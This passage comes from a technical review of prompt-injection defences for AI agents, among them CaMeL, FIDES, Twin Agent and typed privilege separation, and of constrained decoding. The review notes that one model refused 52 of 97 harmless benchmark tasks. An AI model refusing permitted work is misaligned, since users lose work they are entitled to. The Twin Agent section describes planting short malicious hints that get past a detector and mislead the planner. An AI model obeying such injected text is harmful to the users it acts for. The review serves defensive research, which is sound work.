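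The gain may be partly due to the prompts. The ordinary agent used AgentDojo's short default prompt. FIDES's prompt is much longer. It explains variables, but also includes instructions to follow the user's formatting requests and not to invent email addresses. Both instructions are sensible for any agent, and the ordinary agent might have scored better with them.

Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. With every task counted equally, the ordinary GPT-4o agent completed 81.9% of the tasks in the 2025 paper and 72.2% in this one. Largely the same group wrote both papers, yet the 9.7-point difference is larger than most of the effects being compared.

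PRUDENTIA, the new agent in the paper, is FIDES with a policy-aware planner. It must justify opening a variable beforehand, and it can ask the user to vouch for a piece of text instead of seeking approval for each later action. With GPT-5 and no approvals, it completed 72.7% of the tasks, compared with 57.1% for FIDES under the same policies. Much of the utility loss that seemed to come from the policies came from planning without regard to them.

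Kolluri and colleagues also report how many turns each agent took, which gives a rough idea of how many extraction calls a task needs. With GPT-4o, FIDES took about one more turn per workspace task than an ordinary agent with policy checks, and about three more per travel task. The researchers attribute the extra turns to calls to the quarantined model, though the agent may have used some to open variables. If failures are independent, three calls that each fail 2% of the time would ruin 5.9% of tasks. Even rare extraction failures could therefore reduce travel scores by about as much as the 7 points that FIDES lost there with o1.

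One trace in the paper shows an extraction call failing. The user wants a link to reset a password. PRUDENTIA's planner finds the email containing the link and asks the quarantined model to extract it, but the model replies that it needs more information or variables. According to a comment in the trace, this "happens sporadically". The failure is a false insufficiency report, a class that does not appear in the 2025 inspection.

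The task still succeeded because the planner opened the email and read the link itself. It could do this because none of its remaining steps required a trusted context. If it had still needed to make a payment, a person would have had to approve the payment or vouch for the email.

Costa and colleagues reported in 2025 that FIDES failed on the same request for a different reason. It returned the wrong link because it could not distinguish trusted senders from untrusted ones. The mailbox in the later trace does contain a second email about the password, from an AOL address. The quarantined model may therefore have extracted the link correctly, but from an email that the planner should not have used.

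### CaMeL

In most other accounts, CaMeL completes 77% of AgentDojo tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent. This 7-point gap is close to the 6.3-point gap for FIDES with o1, but the two agents may be losing different tasks. CaMeL's planner, unlike that of FIDES, cannot open a variable when an extraction call goes wrong. The two totals also don't show how much of CaMeL's gap comes from policies.

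Later tests suggest that the gap depends heavily on the set-up. Garby, Gordon and Sands reran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, for *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026). With policy checks on, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs (37.5%), which they describe as half its utility with the checks off. The margin of error is ±26.6 points, and they were comparing CaMeL with their own system. Still, the drop fits the pattern in FIDES's banking results, where policies block many of the tasks that require the agent to act on what it has read.

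*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new injections, includes attack-free CaMeL runs on three of the four AgentDojo settings. Across five small or inexpensive models, CaMeL's task completion ranged from 26.3% with GPT-4o-mini to 52.6% with GPT-5.4-mini. These percentages are consistent with the 57 tasks in travel, banking and Slack, which would mean the runs left out workspace, the setting where FIDES lost least. Weaker models and harder settings could both help explain why these scores are far below 77%.

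TACIT, the agent in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), tracks capabilities through a type system. The agent that talks to the user has no special restrictions and works in a single loop, whereas CaMeL separates planning from execution. Despite these differences, TACIT's utility is comparable to CaMeL's on the same models, so it is hard to tell from the total score alone which part of a design causes the loss.

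Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) report the most informative recent test in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. They ran CaMeL without security policies, so any utility it lost came from the two-model design. They also rearranged AgentDojo so that an orchestrator receives the user's request and delegates parts of it to two to four specialist agents, such as one for email and one for the calendar. With CaMeL, each agent has its own planner and quarantined model. The rearrangement made little difference to agents without CaMeL. GPT-5.5, for example, completed 88.7% of the original tasks and 86.6% of the rearranged ones.

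CaMeL reduced utility substantially on the rearranged tasks, but much less with GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 than with the older GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The trend was similar on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about industrial equipment, where CaMeL reduced utility by 21.6 points on average across five models and by 13.4 across the two strongest. As in the FIDES experiments, the same model played both roles, so better planning and better extraction could each have contributed to the smaller losses.

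The Fable 5 results need care because the model refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. It completed 69.1% of the same tasks without CaMeL, so the refusals cannot all be failures from the runs without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that the model recognised features of a benchmark built around attacks, and they report its scores both with and without the refusals. The total of 52 does not separate refusals by the planner, which can end a task before any extraction call, from refusals by the quarantined model, which are themselves failed extractions.

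Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of the failures came from committing to a plan before seeing any data. Sometimes the result of a tool call showed that the task needed another step. An ordinary agent can add the step, but a CaMeL agent can only follow the paths already in its program. Better extraction would help here only if the planner had already written a branch for that case.

The planner also has to know the format of each tool's output in advance, because its program must parse that output before any model has seen it. The researchers had to add a full description of the returned data to every tool before CaMeL reached reasonable utility, and they note that the original CaMeL evaluation needed the same addition. Without those descriptions, the test would have produced many more failures unrelated to the quarantined model.

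Another failure resembles a wrong extraction. In several AssetOpsBench runs, a specialist agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a nearby machine or period instead. The orchestrator had already written its program, which then ran on the substituted data. The values were well formed and came from real records, so a schema check would have accepted them.

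Two of the published traces, both with Gemini 2.5 Pro, show how much the outcome depends on the orchestrator's use of extraction. In both, the user asks the agent to visit Dora's and Eve's websites, invite Dora to Slack and send both of them feedback. In the first trace, the orchestrator never uses the quarantined model to extract Dora's email address. It constructs one from the name of her website and invites `dora@dora-website.com`, although the page gives a Gmail address.

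In the second trace, the agent does make the extraction call and gets the right address, using a schema that lets the model report insufficient information. But the agent's program already contains the feedback, which praises the clean design of a site that no model has looked at. The researchers count this task as completed.

The Slack agent in the same trace then makes three more extraction calls for Dora, to unpack the name, address and message that the orchestrator passed to it. When it later messages Eve, it uses the stored values directly, without any extraction calls. The three calls for Dora were unnecessary, and each could have failed. If the call for the message had failed, the program would have sent her "Welcome to the team, Dora!" instead of the feedback.

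## Case studies of agents with hand-designed schemas

A general assistant has to handle whatever its user asks, so the planners tested on AgentDojo specify a new output format for almost every extraction call. The developer of a single-purpose agent can instead write the schema by hand, after looking at examples of the text it has to cover. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues built three agents this way in *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types* (2025). The scores below come from the paper's 2026 revision, *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*.

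| Agent | Model | Utility, undefended | Utility, defended | Successful injections, undefended | Successful injections, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Calendar scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% |

The shopping and calendar agents lost no utility, while the bug-fixing agent lost 23.3 percentage points. Format failures are unlikely to have caused this loss, because the model provider's structured-output feature enforces the schema.

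### What the planner may read

Jacob and colleagues point out that Willison's original pattern rules out any agent whose next action depends on untrusted text, such as a bug fixer that has to find out what is broken. Their rule, type-directed privilege separation, lets the planner read integers, floating-point numbers, Booleans and choices from a developer-written list. An answer can combine several of these in one object. Free text can go only into an opaque variable, which the planner can pass on but can't read.

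Jacob and colleagues argue that none of the four types can carry an instruction. They acknowledge that their method does not prevent an attacker from influencing the value itself, for example by writing a bug report that directs the planner to the wrong file.

### The shopping and calendar agents

The shopping agent works in WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products. Each of the 500 test instructions describes an item to buy, with constraints such as a colour or a maximum price. Jacob and colleagues ran each instruction five times and counted it as solved if the agent earned the full reward in three of the runs.

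The untrusted text is the product reviews. The quarantined model reads each review and returns two integers, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The planner receives the median of each score and the number of reviews.

The defended agent solved 112 instructions and the undefended agent 109, but this is weak evidence that the extraction worked. WebShop has no reviews of its own, so Jacob and colleagues generated them with GPT-4o, and the original tasks can be solved without them. An agent that received inaccurate scores from the quarantined model might therefore have done about as well.

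The median also makes this agent unusually tolerant of mistakes. Suppose a product has five reviews and each support score has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. The median stays within the range of the correct scores unless at least three are wrong, which happens 0.9% of the time. A task that needed all five values to be correct would fail 41% of the time at the same error rate. Few agents can use a median this way, since an email usually gives Bob's address only once.

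The calendar agent arranges a meeting by email. Jacob and colleagues invented calendars of one-hour slots for 200 people and paired the people up to make 100 email threads. The quarantined model reads the thread and returns a list of the time slots the other person suggested, plus a free-text description of the meeting. The planner compares the slots with the user's calendar and either proposes other times or books the meeting. The planner never sees the description, which goes into the calendar entry as an opaque variable.

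This schema fits its task very well, partly because the researchers built both. Every meeting in their simulation fills a whole-hour slot. In a real inbox, Bob might write "Thursday, but only if Carol's train is on time", and a list of slots can't record that condition. He might also ask whether to book a room. The model that writes the agent's replies receives only the user's original instruction and the newly proposed times, so Bob's question would not reach it.

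The test would not detect either problem. A thread counts as successful if the agent books a meeting that overlaps with nothing in either calendar, whatever the description contains. Even a wrong time can pass, because a random slot that is free for the user is also free for the other person about two times in three (the calendars have 63 slots a week and an average of 20 events). The 91% score therefore shows that the agent usually finds a workable time, which is a looser standard than extracting the time the other person suggested.

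### A bug report with nowhere to put the facts

Jacob and colleagues tested the bug-fixing agent on 180 bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real issues from public code repositories. An agent solves a task if its patch passes the benchmark's tests. The undefended agent reads the report, searches the code, edits it and runs tests. It solved 123 of the 180 tasks, and the defended agent solved 81.

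In the defended agent, the quarantined model reads the report and can search a read-only copy of the repository, so it has more tools than the quarantined models described so far. It works out which code is involved and passes the locations to the planner. The planner can read and edit the repository but never sees the report. The message identifies the file by its position in a sorted list instead of by name.

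The 2025 version of the schema contained only a file number and a list of line numbers. The revision adds two enumerations, one of 52 bug categories and one of eight roles for a region of code.

Suppose a user of some invoicing software submits this report:

> Invoice totals are wrong for customers with a credit note. A £100 order with a £30 credit comes out as £130 instead of £70. If the credit is larger than the order, the total should be zero and the remaining credit should carry over to the next invoice. Refunds should stay as they are, because our accounts team relies on how they work now. All of this was fine in version 2.3.

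The quarantined model might return the following, with field names simplified:

```
{
  "category": "calculation error",
  "regions": [
    {"file": 214, "lines": [88, 89, 90],
     "role": "region suspected to contain the bug"},
    {"file": 371, "lines": [12, 13, 14],
     "role": "test region that likely covers the buggy behavior"}
  ]
}
```

| Fact in the report | What the planner receives |
|---|---|
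| The software miscalculates something | the category |
| The code and tests involved | two file numbers with line numbers |
| £100 with a £30 credit should give £70 | nothing |
| A larger credit gives zero, and the rest carries over | nothing |
| Refunds must not change | nothing |
| Version 2.3 was correct | nothing |

The planner opens file 214 and finds that line 89 adds the credit instead of subtracting it. This is easy to fix, but with a £120 credit on a £100 order, the corrected code produces a total of −£20. If the benchmark's tests require a total of £0, the patch fails and the task scores nothing.

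The loss here comes from a schema that is too narrow for the task, not from a mistake by either model. The answer fits the schema and every value in it is correct, so the counterfactual test described earlier would recover nothing.

The permitted types are only part of the problem. The amounts 100, 30 and 70 are integers, and a designer could add fields for an input and its expected result. But other reports would need fields for dates, file formats or the order of a list, and the rule about carrying credit over is hard to express except as a sentence. An opaque variable could store that sentence, but the planner has to read the rule to write the code for it.

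### Whether missing context explains the drop

Jacob and colleagues attribute the lower score to SWE-bench tasks, where the wording of the report often matters for the repair. This is plausible, since the survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study that found explicit solutions in the issue descriptions of 32.67% of SWE-bench tasks. An agent that can read the report can apply such a solution, but the typed message has no field for it.

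If the same proportion held for the 180 bug reports, about 59 would contain a solution. The defended agent solved 42 fewer tasks than the undefended one, so losing these solutions could in principle account for the whole drop. However, the study covered SWE-bench more broadly, and the planner could probably rediscover some of the solutions by reading the code.

The length of an issue report doesn't show how much useful context it contains. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), a version of SWE-bench in several programming languages, reports no consistent relationship between an issue's length and an agent's chance of resolving it. Longer issues had lower resolution rates in Python and higher ones in Go. Some long issues give precise directions to the faulty code, while others are long because the bug is complicated.

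The defended agent's lower score may have causes other than the narrow schema. The defended agent has a planning stage and a judge that the undefended agent lacks, and Jacob and colleagues did not test these parts separately. Either part could have lowered the score, or raised it and offset some of the loss from the narrow schema.

The quarantined model may also have sent the planner to the wrong code, which would be an ordinary content failure. While developing the 2025 design, the researchers found that the planner did better when they told it to treat the file as a strong hint, because some fixes depend on code in other files. The locations in the message were evidently sometimes incomplete.

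A few more runs could separate these explanations. In a test without attackers, a researcher could show the full report to the defended agent's planner while keeping the planning stage and the judge. If utility returned to about 68%, the missing text would explain the drop. To measure the content failures, the researcher could replace the locations the quarantined model returned with those changed in the repository's accepted fix.

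Another approach would be to withhold the same information from the undefended agent. *Asking What Matters* (2026) provides a method for this. It labelled the kinds of information in 500 SWE-bench issues and had GPT-5 rewrite each issue three times, leaving out a random selection of those kinds. The researchers checked 50 of the 1,500 rewrites by hand. If the rewrites instead left out everything the typed schema can't express, the undefended agent's score would show the effect of the missing facts without any change to the agent itself.

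Jacob and colleagues call 45.0% still substantial and compare it with the 48.0% that Claude 3.7 Sonnet achieved on SWE-bench Lite without a defence. They used a selected subset of the benchmark, so the two scores may not cover the same tasks. They also expect stronger models to help. A stronger planner could infer more from the surrounding code and tests, but the invoicing repository may not specify what to do with leftover credit.

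### Moving the work to the designer

The bug-fixing schema took "considerable testing" on a development split, the tasks Jacob and colleagues used for tuning. They list the difficulty of finding a suitable schema as a limitation and suggest automating the search.

Some of the difficulty of isolation has therefore moved from run time to design time. This helps because a designer, unlike the planner of a general agent, can read hundreds of old bug reports before choosing the fields, and can discover that a schema is too narrow before any user depends on it.

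But the utility score doesn't include this labour, and it was measured with a schema that the researchers had already improved on similar tasks. A team that wrote a schema for its own issue tracker and deployed it without testing it would probably lose more than 23 points. Writing every schema by hand is hardly practical for an assistant that might have to do tasks as varied as booking a hotel and paying a bill.

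### Short hints instead of typed fields

Some of the same researchers later criticised restricted channels of this kind. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) argue that untrusted text mixes relevant and irrelevant information in ways that the designer of a fixed format can't anticipate. Their design replaces the typed fields with short pieces of free text.

Twin Agent also has two models, a planner and one that corresponds to the quarantined model. The second model reads the bug report and everything the planner has done so far. At each step it can send the planner a hint of up to 100 characters, or nothing if the planner already has enough information. Its instructions limit the hints to facts stated in the report. The planner keeps nearly the same instructions and tools as the undefended agent.

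In the invoicing example, the quarantined model could wait until the planner had found line 89 and then send a 67-character hint: "If the credit exceeds the order, the total must be 0, not negative." Nobody had to predict that a bug report would contain such a rule, and the quarantined model can choose its hint based on the planner's next step.

Hu and colleagues tested Twin Agent with GPT-5.2 on 232 debugging tasks from SWE-bench Lite. It solved 62.5% of them and the undefended agent solved 61.2%, a difference of three tasks. The researchers also tested an agent whose quarantined model could send nothing to the planner. That planner had to repair bugs without any description of them, and the agent solved none of the tasks.

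These results support the explanation that missing context caused the earlier drop, since the same model lost no utility when it received a little free text. But the experiments also differed in other ways. Hu and colleagues used 232 tasks instead of 180, and their undefended agent scored 7 points lower than the earlier paper's. Twin Agent also sends information repeatedly during the repair, so the gain may come partly from better timing.

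As the researchers raised the limit on hint length from 50 to 200 characters, both utility and the success rate of attacks designed for this system rose. They measured utility on only 20 tasks, so each task accounts for 5 percentage points. With limits of 50 and 100 characters, the agent cost about twice as much to run as the undefended one.

On AgentDojo, with a limit of 200 characters and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Twin Agent completed 62.9% of tasks, compared with 61.9% for the undefended agent and 30.9% for CaMeL. Hu and colleagues allowed CaMeL three planning attempts instead of ten, which they say lowered its score from about 35%. In Slack, Twin Agent completed five fewer tasks than the undefended agent, and utility fell from 90.5% to 66.7%. Gains in the other three settings, mostly travel and banking, made up for this loss.

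Because of this flexibility, Twin Agent cannot guarantee that no attacker's text reaches the planner. A hundred characters of ordinary text can carry up to about 657 bits, compared with fewer than 6 for a choice among 52 bug categories. Hu and colleagues assume that short injections rarely work against strong models, and they add a detector that blocks suspicious hints.

The researchers tested this assumption by using a language model to search for short hints that might cause the planner to do something harmful. They then added an instruction to each bug report for the quarantined model to copy one of these hints word for word. In separate tests, the quarantined model always followed this instruction. Malicious hints got past the detector in 57 of the 232 tasks, and in 11 of those 57 the planner carried out the harmful action.

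One successful hint falsely claimed that a file failed to load because it lacked a required string. Both this claim and the rule about leftover credit look like facts from a bug report, so a channel open enough to carry the rule can also carry the false claim. When Hu and colleagues reran the 11 successful attacks five times each, none succeeded again, but they still count any success as a security failure.

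### Summaries instead of answers

ORBIT, a framework for testing the security of groups of AI agents (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), includes a version of the dual-model pattern with no schema. The quarantined model summarises the output of every tool in free text, and the planner reads the summary instead of the original. The planner sends no question, so the quarantined model has to predict which details will matter.

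A summary can leave out something the planner needs, even though it can't break a schema. Under its instructions, the quarantined model must be concise, may copy only plain facts such as filenames, numbers and short identifiers, and may not repeat web addresses from untrusted sources. A user who asked for a password-reset link, as in the AgentDojo task described earlier, would presumably not get it.

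Hagag and colleagues measured the drop in performance on groups of SWE-bench issues that several GPT-5.4 agents resolve together in one repository. Without attacks, the share of issues resolved fell from 55.5% to 46.5%. Pairing results by task, they estimated the drop at 9.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.0). They attribute it to information lost in the summaries.

| Design | What reaches the planner | Coding tasks | Undefended | Defended |
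|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type-directed separation | numbers and listed choices | 180 bug reports, GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% |
| Twin Agent | hints of up to 100 characters | 232 bug reports, GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 62.5% |
| No communication | nothing from the report | 232 bug reports, GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 0.0% |
| ORBIT's dual-model defence | summaries of tool outputs | 50 groups of issues, GPT-5.4 | 55.5% | 46.5% |

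The agents in this table differ in which text they hide. Jacob and colleagues and Hu and colleagues hide the bug report but let the planner read the repository directly. ORBIT's defence summarises whatever the tools return, including source code. Its agents probably see the issue in full, because it is their assigned task, but they have to edit files that they know mainly from descriptions. They lose information about the code rather than about the bug, so a better schema for bug reports would not reduce the loss.

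On harmless web-browsing tasks, GPT-5.4's completion rate fell from 90.5% to 80.8% with the summaries. The drop could be due to chance, because the rates come from only 42 and 52 tasks.

The planner in ORBIT's defence also has weaker protection than one that reads only typed values, because an attacker's instructions can reach it through a summary. Willison's original design would have hidden that summary from the planner. ORBIT's only safeguard is the instruction to describe such text neutrally and flag it with a warning. The published experiments cover harmful user requests, compromised agents and collusion between agents, but not injections hidden in tool outputs, which the dual-model pattern was designed to stop. They therefore don't show how much security against those injections the defence gained in exchange for the 9.2 points.

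## Experiments on constrained decoding

Constrained decoding prevents format failures by blocking, at each step of the answer, every continuation that would break the schema. When the planner requests a number from a quarantined model, the model has to return a number, but that number can still be wrong. The constraint can even replace a format failure that software would have detected with a wrong value that nobody notices.

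### The algorithm

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one. Constrained decoding changes this procedure as follows:

1. Before the answer begins, the software compiles the schema into a grammar or an automaton, which keeps track of what may come next. After `"people":`, for instance, a whole number has to follow.
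2. At each step, the software finds the tokens that can still lead to a valid answer and sets the probability of all the others to zero. This is called masking.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, *Z*, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. It samples a token, adds it to the answer, updates the automaton and repeats until the answer is complete.

Programs that perform constrained decoding are called engines, and their speeds differ widely. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) measured two of them on 14 schemas. XGrammar compiled a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds. Outlines took 2.0 to 4.9 seconds on average, depending on the model, and 19.5 seconds in the worst case. An application that always uses the same schema has to wait for compilation only once, but a general agent's planner writes a new schema for almost every extraction call.

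### A Boolean with no room for "unknown"

Suppose the user wants a projector for the meeting if the room doesn't already have one. The planner asks the quarantined model whether the room has a projector and specifies a Boolean. Bob's email doesn't mention projectors. Without a constraint, the model would answer "unknown" with probability 0.7, "true" with probability 0.2 and "false" with probability 0.1. (To keep the arithmetic simple, each answer is one token.)

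The mask removes "unknown", which leaves a total probability of 0.3. Dividing by that total raises the probability of "true" from 0.2 to 0.67 and of "false" from 0.1 to 0.33.

| Set-up | "unknown" | "true" | "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean requested, no constraint | 70%, and the schema check rejects it | 20% | 10% |
| Constrained to a Boolean | impossible | 67% | 33% |
| Constrained to true, false or "unknown" | 70%, and the schema check accepts it | 20% | 10% |

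Without the constraint, 70% of these calls end in a format failure, which the controller can detect. With the constraint, every answer passes the format check, but two thirds are content failures that report a projector the email doesn't mention. If the software always picks the most probable token, as it does in many experiments, the constrained answer is always "true".

When "unknown" is an allowed answer (last row), the mask removes nothing, so the probabilities don't change, and in most calls the model correctly reports that the information is insufficient. Allowing "unknown" helps only if the model recognises that the information is missing. It also lets an attacker send slightly more information through the answer.

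The prompt usually states the schema, and a model told to answer true or false will probably put less than 0.7 on "unknown". The mask then changes the output probabilities less, but the model may still be guessing because of the prompt.

Developers already give models alternatives to guessing. The writing tutor in *Prober.ai* (2026) uses a schema in which every field is required, but the model can return `null` for the fields that quote a student's text. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026), a study of hospital discharge notes, the prompt tells the model to prefer "not_documented" to a guess. For lists, however, the fallback is "other", which could mean either that the note is unclear or that it describes something outside the listed categories. BoundaryML's *structured outputs create false confidence*, a post by a company with a rival product, gives the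 example of someone sending a picture of an elephant to a program that reads receipts. If the schema allows only receipts, the model can't report that the picture isn't one.

### More right answers and more unnoticed errors

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that the constraint cannot make a correct answer less likely, as long as the schema permits that answer and the prompt and any preceding reasoning stay the same. For an answer of *T* tokens that fits the schema, the new probability is

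*P*(answer, constrained) = *P*(answer) ÷ (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*_T)

where each *Z* is the total probability the model gave to the permitted tokens at that step. No *Z* is greater than 1, so the probability of a permitted answer can only rise or stay the same.

In the projector example, the schema doesn't permit the correct answer, so that answer's probability falls from 0.7 to 0. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this exception but consider it rare, because a schema can usually restrict the form of an answer and leave its content open. A planner that specifies a Boolean for an email it hasn't read, however, restricts the content.

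The proof is about accuracy, which counts a rejected answer and a wrong answer as equally bad. Suppose the email had said that the room has a projector, and the model's probabilities were the same. The constraint would raise the chance of the right answer from 20% to 67%, but also the chance of an unnoticed wrong answer from 10% to 33%. An agent can try again or ask the user when an answer is rejected, but it acts on a wrong answer that goes unnoticed.

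Wrong answers can gain more probability than right ones because the mask works token by token. Imagine a schema that permits only "Monday" and "Tuesday morning" for a meeting. The model gives "Monday" 40%, "Tuesday evening" 59% and "Tuesday morning" 1%. Both "Monday" and "Tuesday" are valid first words, so the mask removes neither, and the model starts with "Tuesday" 60% of the time. The mask then permits only "morning", so the constrained model returns "Tuesday morning" 60% of the time, up from 1% without the mask.

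Rescaling the probabilities of complete answers would avoid this and give "Tuesday morning" a probability of 1 ÷ 41, or 2.4%. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) explain in *The Format Tax* that sampling this way exactly is intractable, though several methods approximate it.

### What the guarantee covers

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer constrained decoding as a structured-output mode. They guarantee that a completed answer will fit any schema they accept.

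Constrained decoding can still produce incomplete answers. The mask restricts which tokens can come next but not how many the model writes, so an answer that reaches the output limit is cut off. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, constrained decoding raised the share of valid JSON from 65.0% to 96.2%, and unfinished answers probably explain most of the remaining failures. Required fields can make truncation more likely, because the model can't skip a long section and close the object early.

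The model may also refuse. If the schema has a free-text field, the model can put its refusal there, and a schema check will accept it as a value. A provider may instead return the refusal outside the schema, and then the controller gets no value.

Schemas can't express every rule. In Verma's study of structured output, the schema specifies two to five entities mentioned in a question and the identifier of the main one. An engine can enforce the number of entities and the pattern of the identifier, but JSON Schema can't require the identifier to belong to a listed entity. Enforcing the minimum of two also forces the model to produce a second entity when the question mentions only one.

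No provider supports all of JSON Schema. According to the early 2026 documentation quoted in *ExtractBench*, Anthropic prohibits schemas that refer to themselves and rejects those above a complexity threshold, while Google warns that its API "may reject very large or deeply nested schemas."

### Which schemas the engines can handle

In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) collected 9,558 schemas from public code, programming interfaces and configuration files. They ran the open-source engines with a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and tested OpenAI's and Google's services with the providers' own models. The table shows the share of schemas for which each set-up produced a valid answer.

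| Set-up | Function calls | 10–30 fields | 100–500 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama without a constraint | 90% | 65% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 86% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 95% | 75% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 79% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 59% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 29% | 9% |

With large schemas, every set-up failed more often than it succeeded. Outlines did worse than unconstrained decoding, mainly because it ran out of time. Geng and colleagues allowed 40 seconds for compilation and 40 for generation. OpenAI's service rejected most of the larger schemas, but its answers were nearly always valid for those it accepted. These figures are from January 2025. Guidance, the engine that did best, belongs to the project that hosts the benchmark.

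Geng and colleagues excluded schemas with fewer than ten fields from the experiments as too easy. An extraction call for Bob's address would therefore be easier than anything in this table.

An engine can also accept a schema and enforce it incorrectly. The researchers tested this with the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of rules. XGrammar allowed invalid answers in 38 of them and Guidance in one. Some engines also blocked valid answers, which is more dangerous in an agent because the blocked answer may be the correct one. An ordinary schema check afterwards will catch invalid answers that an engine allows, so the controller should run one even with constrained decoding on.

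*ExtractBench* tested more recent models (GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, and Claude Opus and Sonnet 4.5) on 35 long or complicated documents. The share of valid answers fell from 51% (107 of 210) with the schema in the prompt to 37% (77 of 210) with each provider's structured-output mode.

Most of this drop came from the 31-field résumé schema, which all three providers rejected. It had produced 26 valid answers in prompt mode. The two Claude models succeeded only with the sports results schema. OpenAI's models did far better on research papers than in prompt mode, where they had often returned nothing for long outputs. GPT-5.2's share of correct fields on these papers rose from 6.2% to 51.0%.

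The researchers also report that GPT-5's score on credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0%, and suggest that enforcing the grammar might compete with reading the document. The drop could also be due to invalid answers, which scored zero. With only ten agreements, two invalid answers would have lowered the score to about 69.5% even if accuracy on the others hadn't changed.

### The dispute over answer quality

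Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that format restrictions make models reason less well. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and two open models on arithmetic problems and simple puzzles, including Last Letter, in which the model joins the last letters of four names. The models answered in free text, followed instructions to use a format such as JSON, or used the provider's "JSON mode", which guarantees valid JSON but not a particular schema. Scores were usually lowest in JSON mode.

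The order of the fields partly explains why JSON mode did worse than free text on the Last Letter task. Every GPT-3.5 Turbo response in JSON mode gave the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not inform the answer. On classification tasks, JSON mode did as well as free text or better, which the researchers attribute to the smaller set of possible answers.

Kurt, who works for the structured-generation company .txt, replied in *Say What You Mean* that the prompts were at fault. One of the worst JSON results came from a prompt that included "You must use the tool" without describing a tool, mentioning JSON or giving a schema. Kurt rewrote the prompt and reran the tests on Llama-3-8B. With the same JSON prompt, the model solved 73% of the Last Letter puzzles without a constraint and 77% with one, a difference of about six of the 150 puzzles. Scores on the other two tasks were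 1 and 3 points higher with the constraint.

The choice of parser affected the scores more than the constraint did. Kurt used three parsers to score one set of free-text answers that Tam and colleagues had recorded. A strict search pattern found the right answer in 35% of cases, the language model that Tam and colleagues had used as a parser in 57%, and a more flexible pattern in 61%. The strict pattern rejected answers such as "e-S-S-E", which had the correct letters but unexpected hyphens.

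Tam and colleagues' own later test also supports the constraint. They used GPT-4o-mini with OpenAI's newer mode, which enforces a full schema.

| Task | Free text | JSON by instruction | JSON with an enforced schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (GSM8K) | 94.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 82.9% | 81.5% | 81.8% |
| Last Letter | 83.1% | 84.7% | 86.1% |

Enforcing the schema gave slightly higher scores than instructions alone on all three tasks, though two of the three gains are small compared with the variation between prompts. Arithmetic scores drop from free text to JSON even without enforcement, so the constraint can't be the only cause of the drop.

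Geng and colleagues reran the same three tasks on Llama-3.1-8B with prompts based on Kurt's. All four engines matched or beat the unconstrained model, and Guidance gained between 3.3 and 3.7 points. Geng and colleagues also describe how a constraint could cause an error. If it blocks the comma when a model is about to write "89,000", the model may write "890000" instead, which is a valid number but ten times too large.

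### The same prompt with and without a constraint

Lee and colleagues separated the performance lost by requesting a format from the performance lost by enforcing it. They tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four commercial models on mathematics, science questions and logic puzzles. They ran each prompt that requested a format both with and without a decoding constraint.

For the open models, average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% with a format request and 55.7% with the constraint as well. Requesting the format lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Individual results varied widely. On mathematics in JSON, SmolLM3-3B's accuracy fell by 11.9 points with the request alone and by 22.8 with the constraint.

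Three of the commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, lost little or nothing when they had to answer in constrained JSON. In constrained XML, however, GPT-5.4-nano's mathematics score fell by 59 points. Instead of solving the problem, it sometimes filled the answer field with text like "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", which a schema check would accept because it is a string.

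Nguyen and colleagues found that constraints helped open models under matched prompts, whereas Lee and colleagues found a small loss. The two groups scored answers differently, which explains at least part of the disagreement. Lee and colleagues looked for the answer even in output that broke the format, so the unconstrained model got credit for correct but malformed answers. Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if software couldn't extract it. Their scoring is closer to what happens in an agent, where the next tool can't use a value that the controller can't parse.

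In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, six models solved the Last Letter task in free text and then converted the result to JSON. Constraining the second step raised accuracy by 1.1 to 2.7 points. Most of the gain in their Last Letter experiments came from rules about content, such as requiring exactly four letters, rather than from enforcing JSON. A planner could add similar rules, for example that a room must hold at least one person. But the researchers already knew that every correct answer had four letters, and a planner has no such advance knowledge of what an email contains.

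### Drafting first, and smaller models

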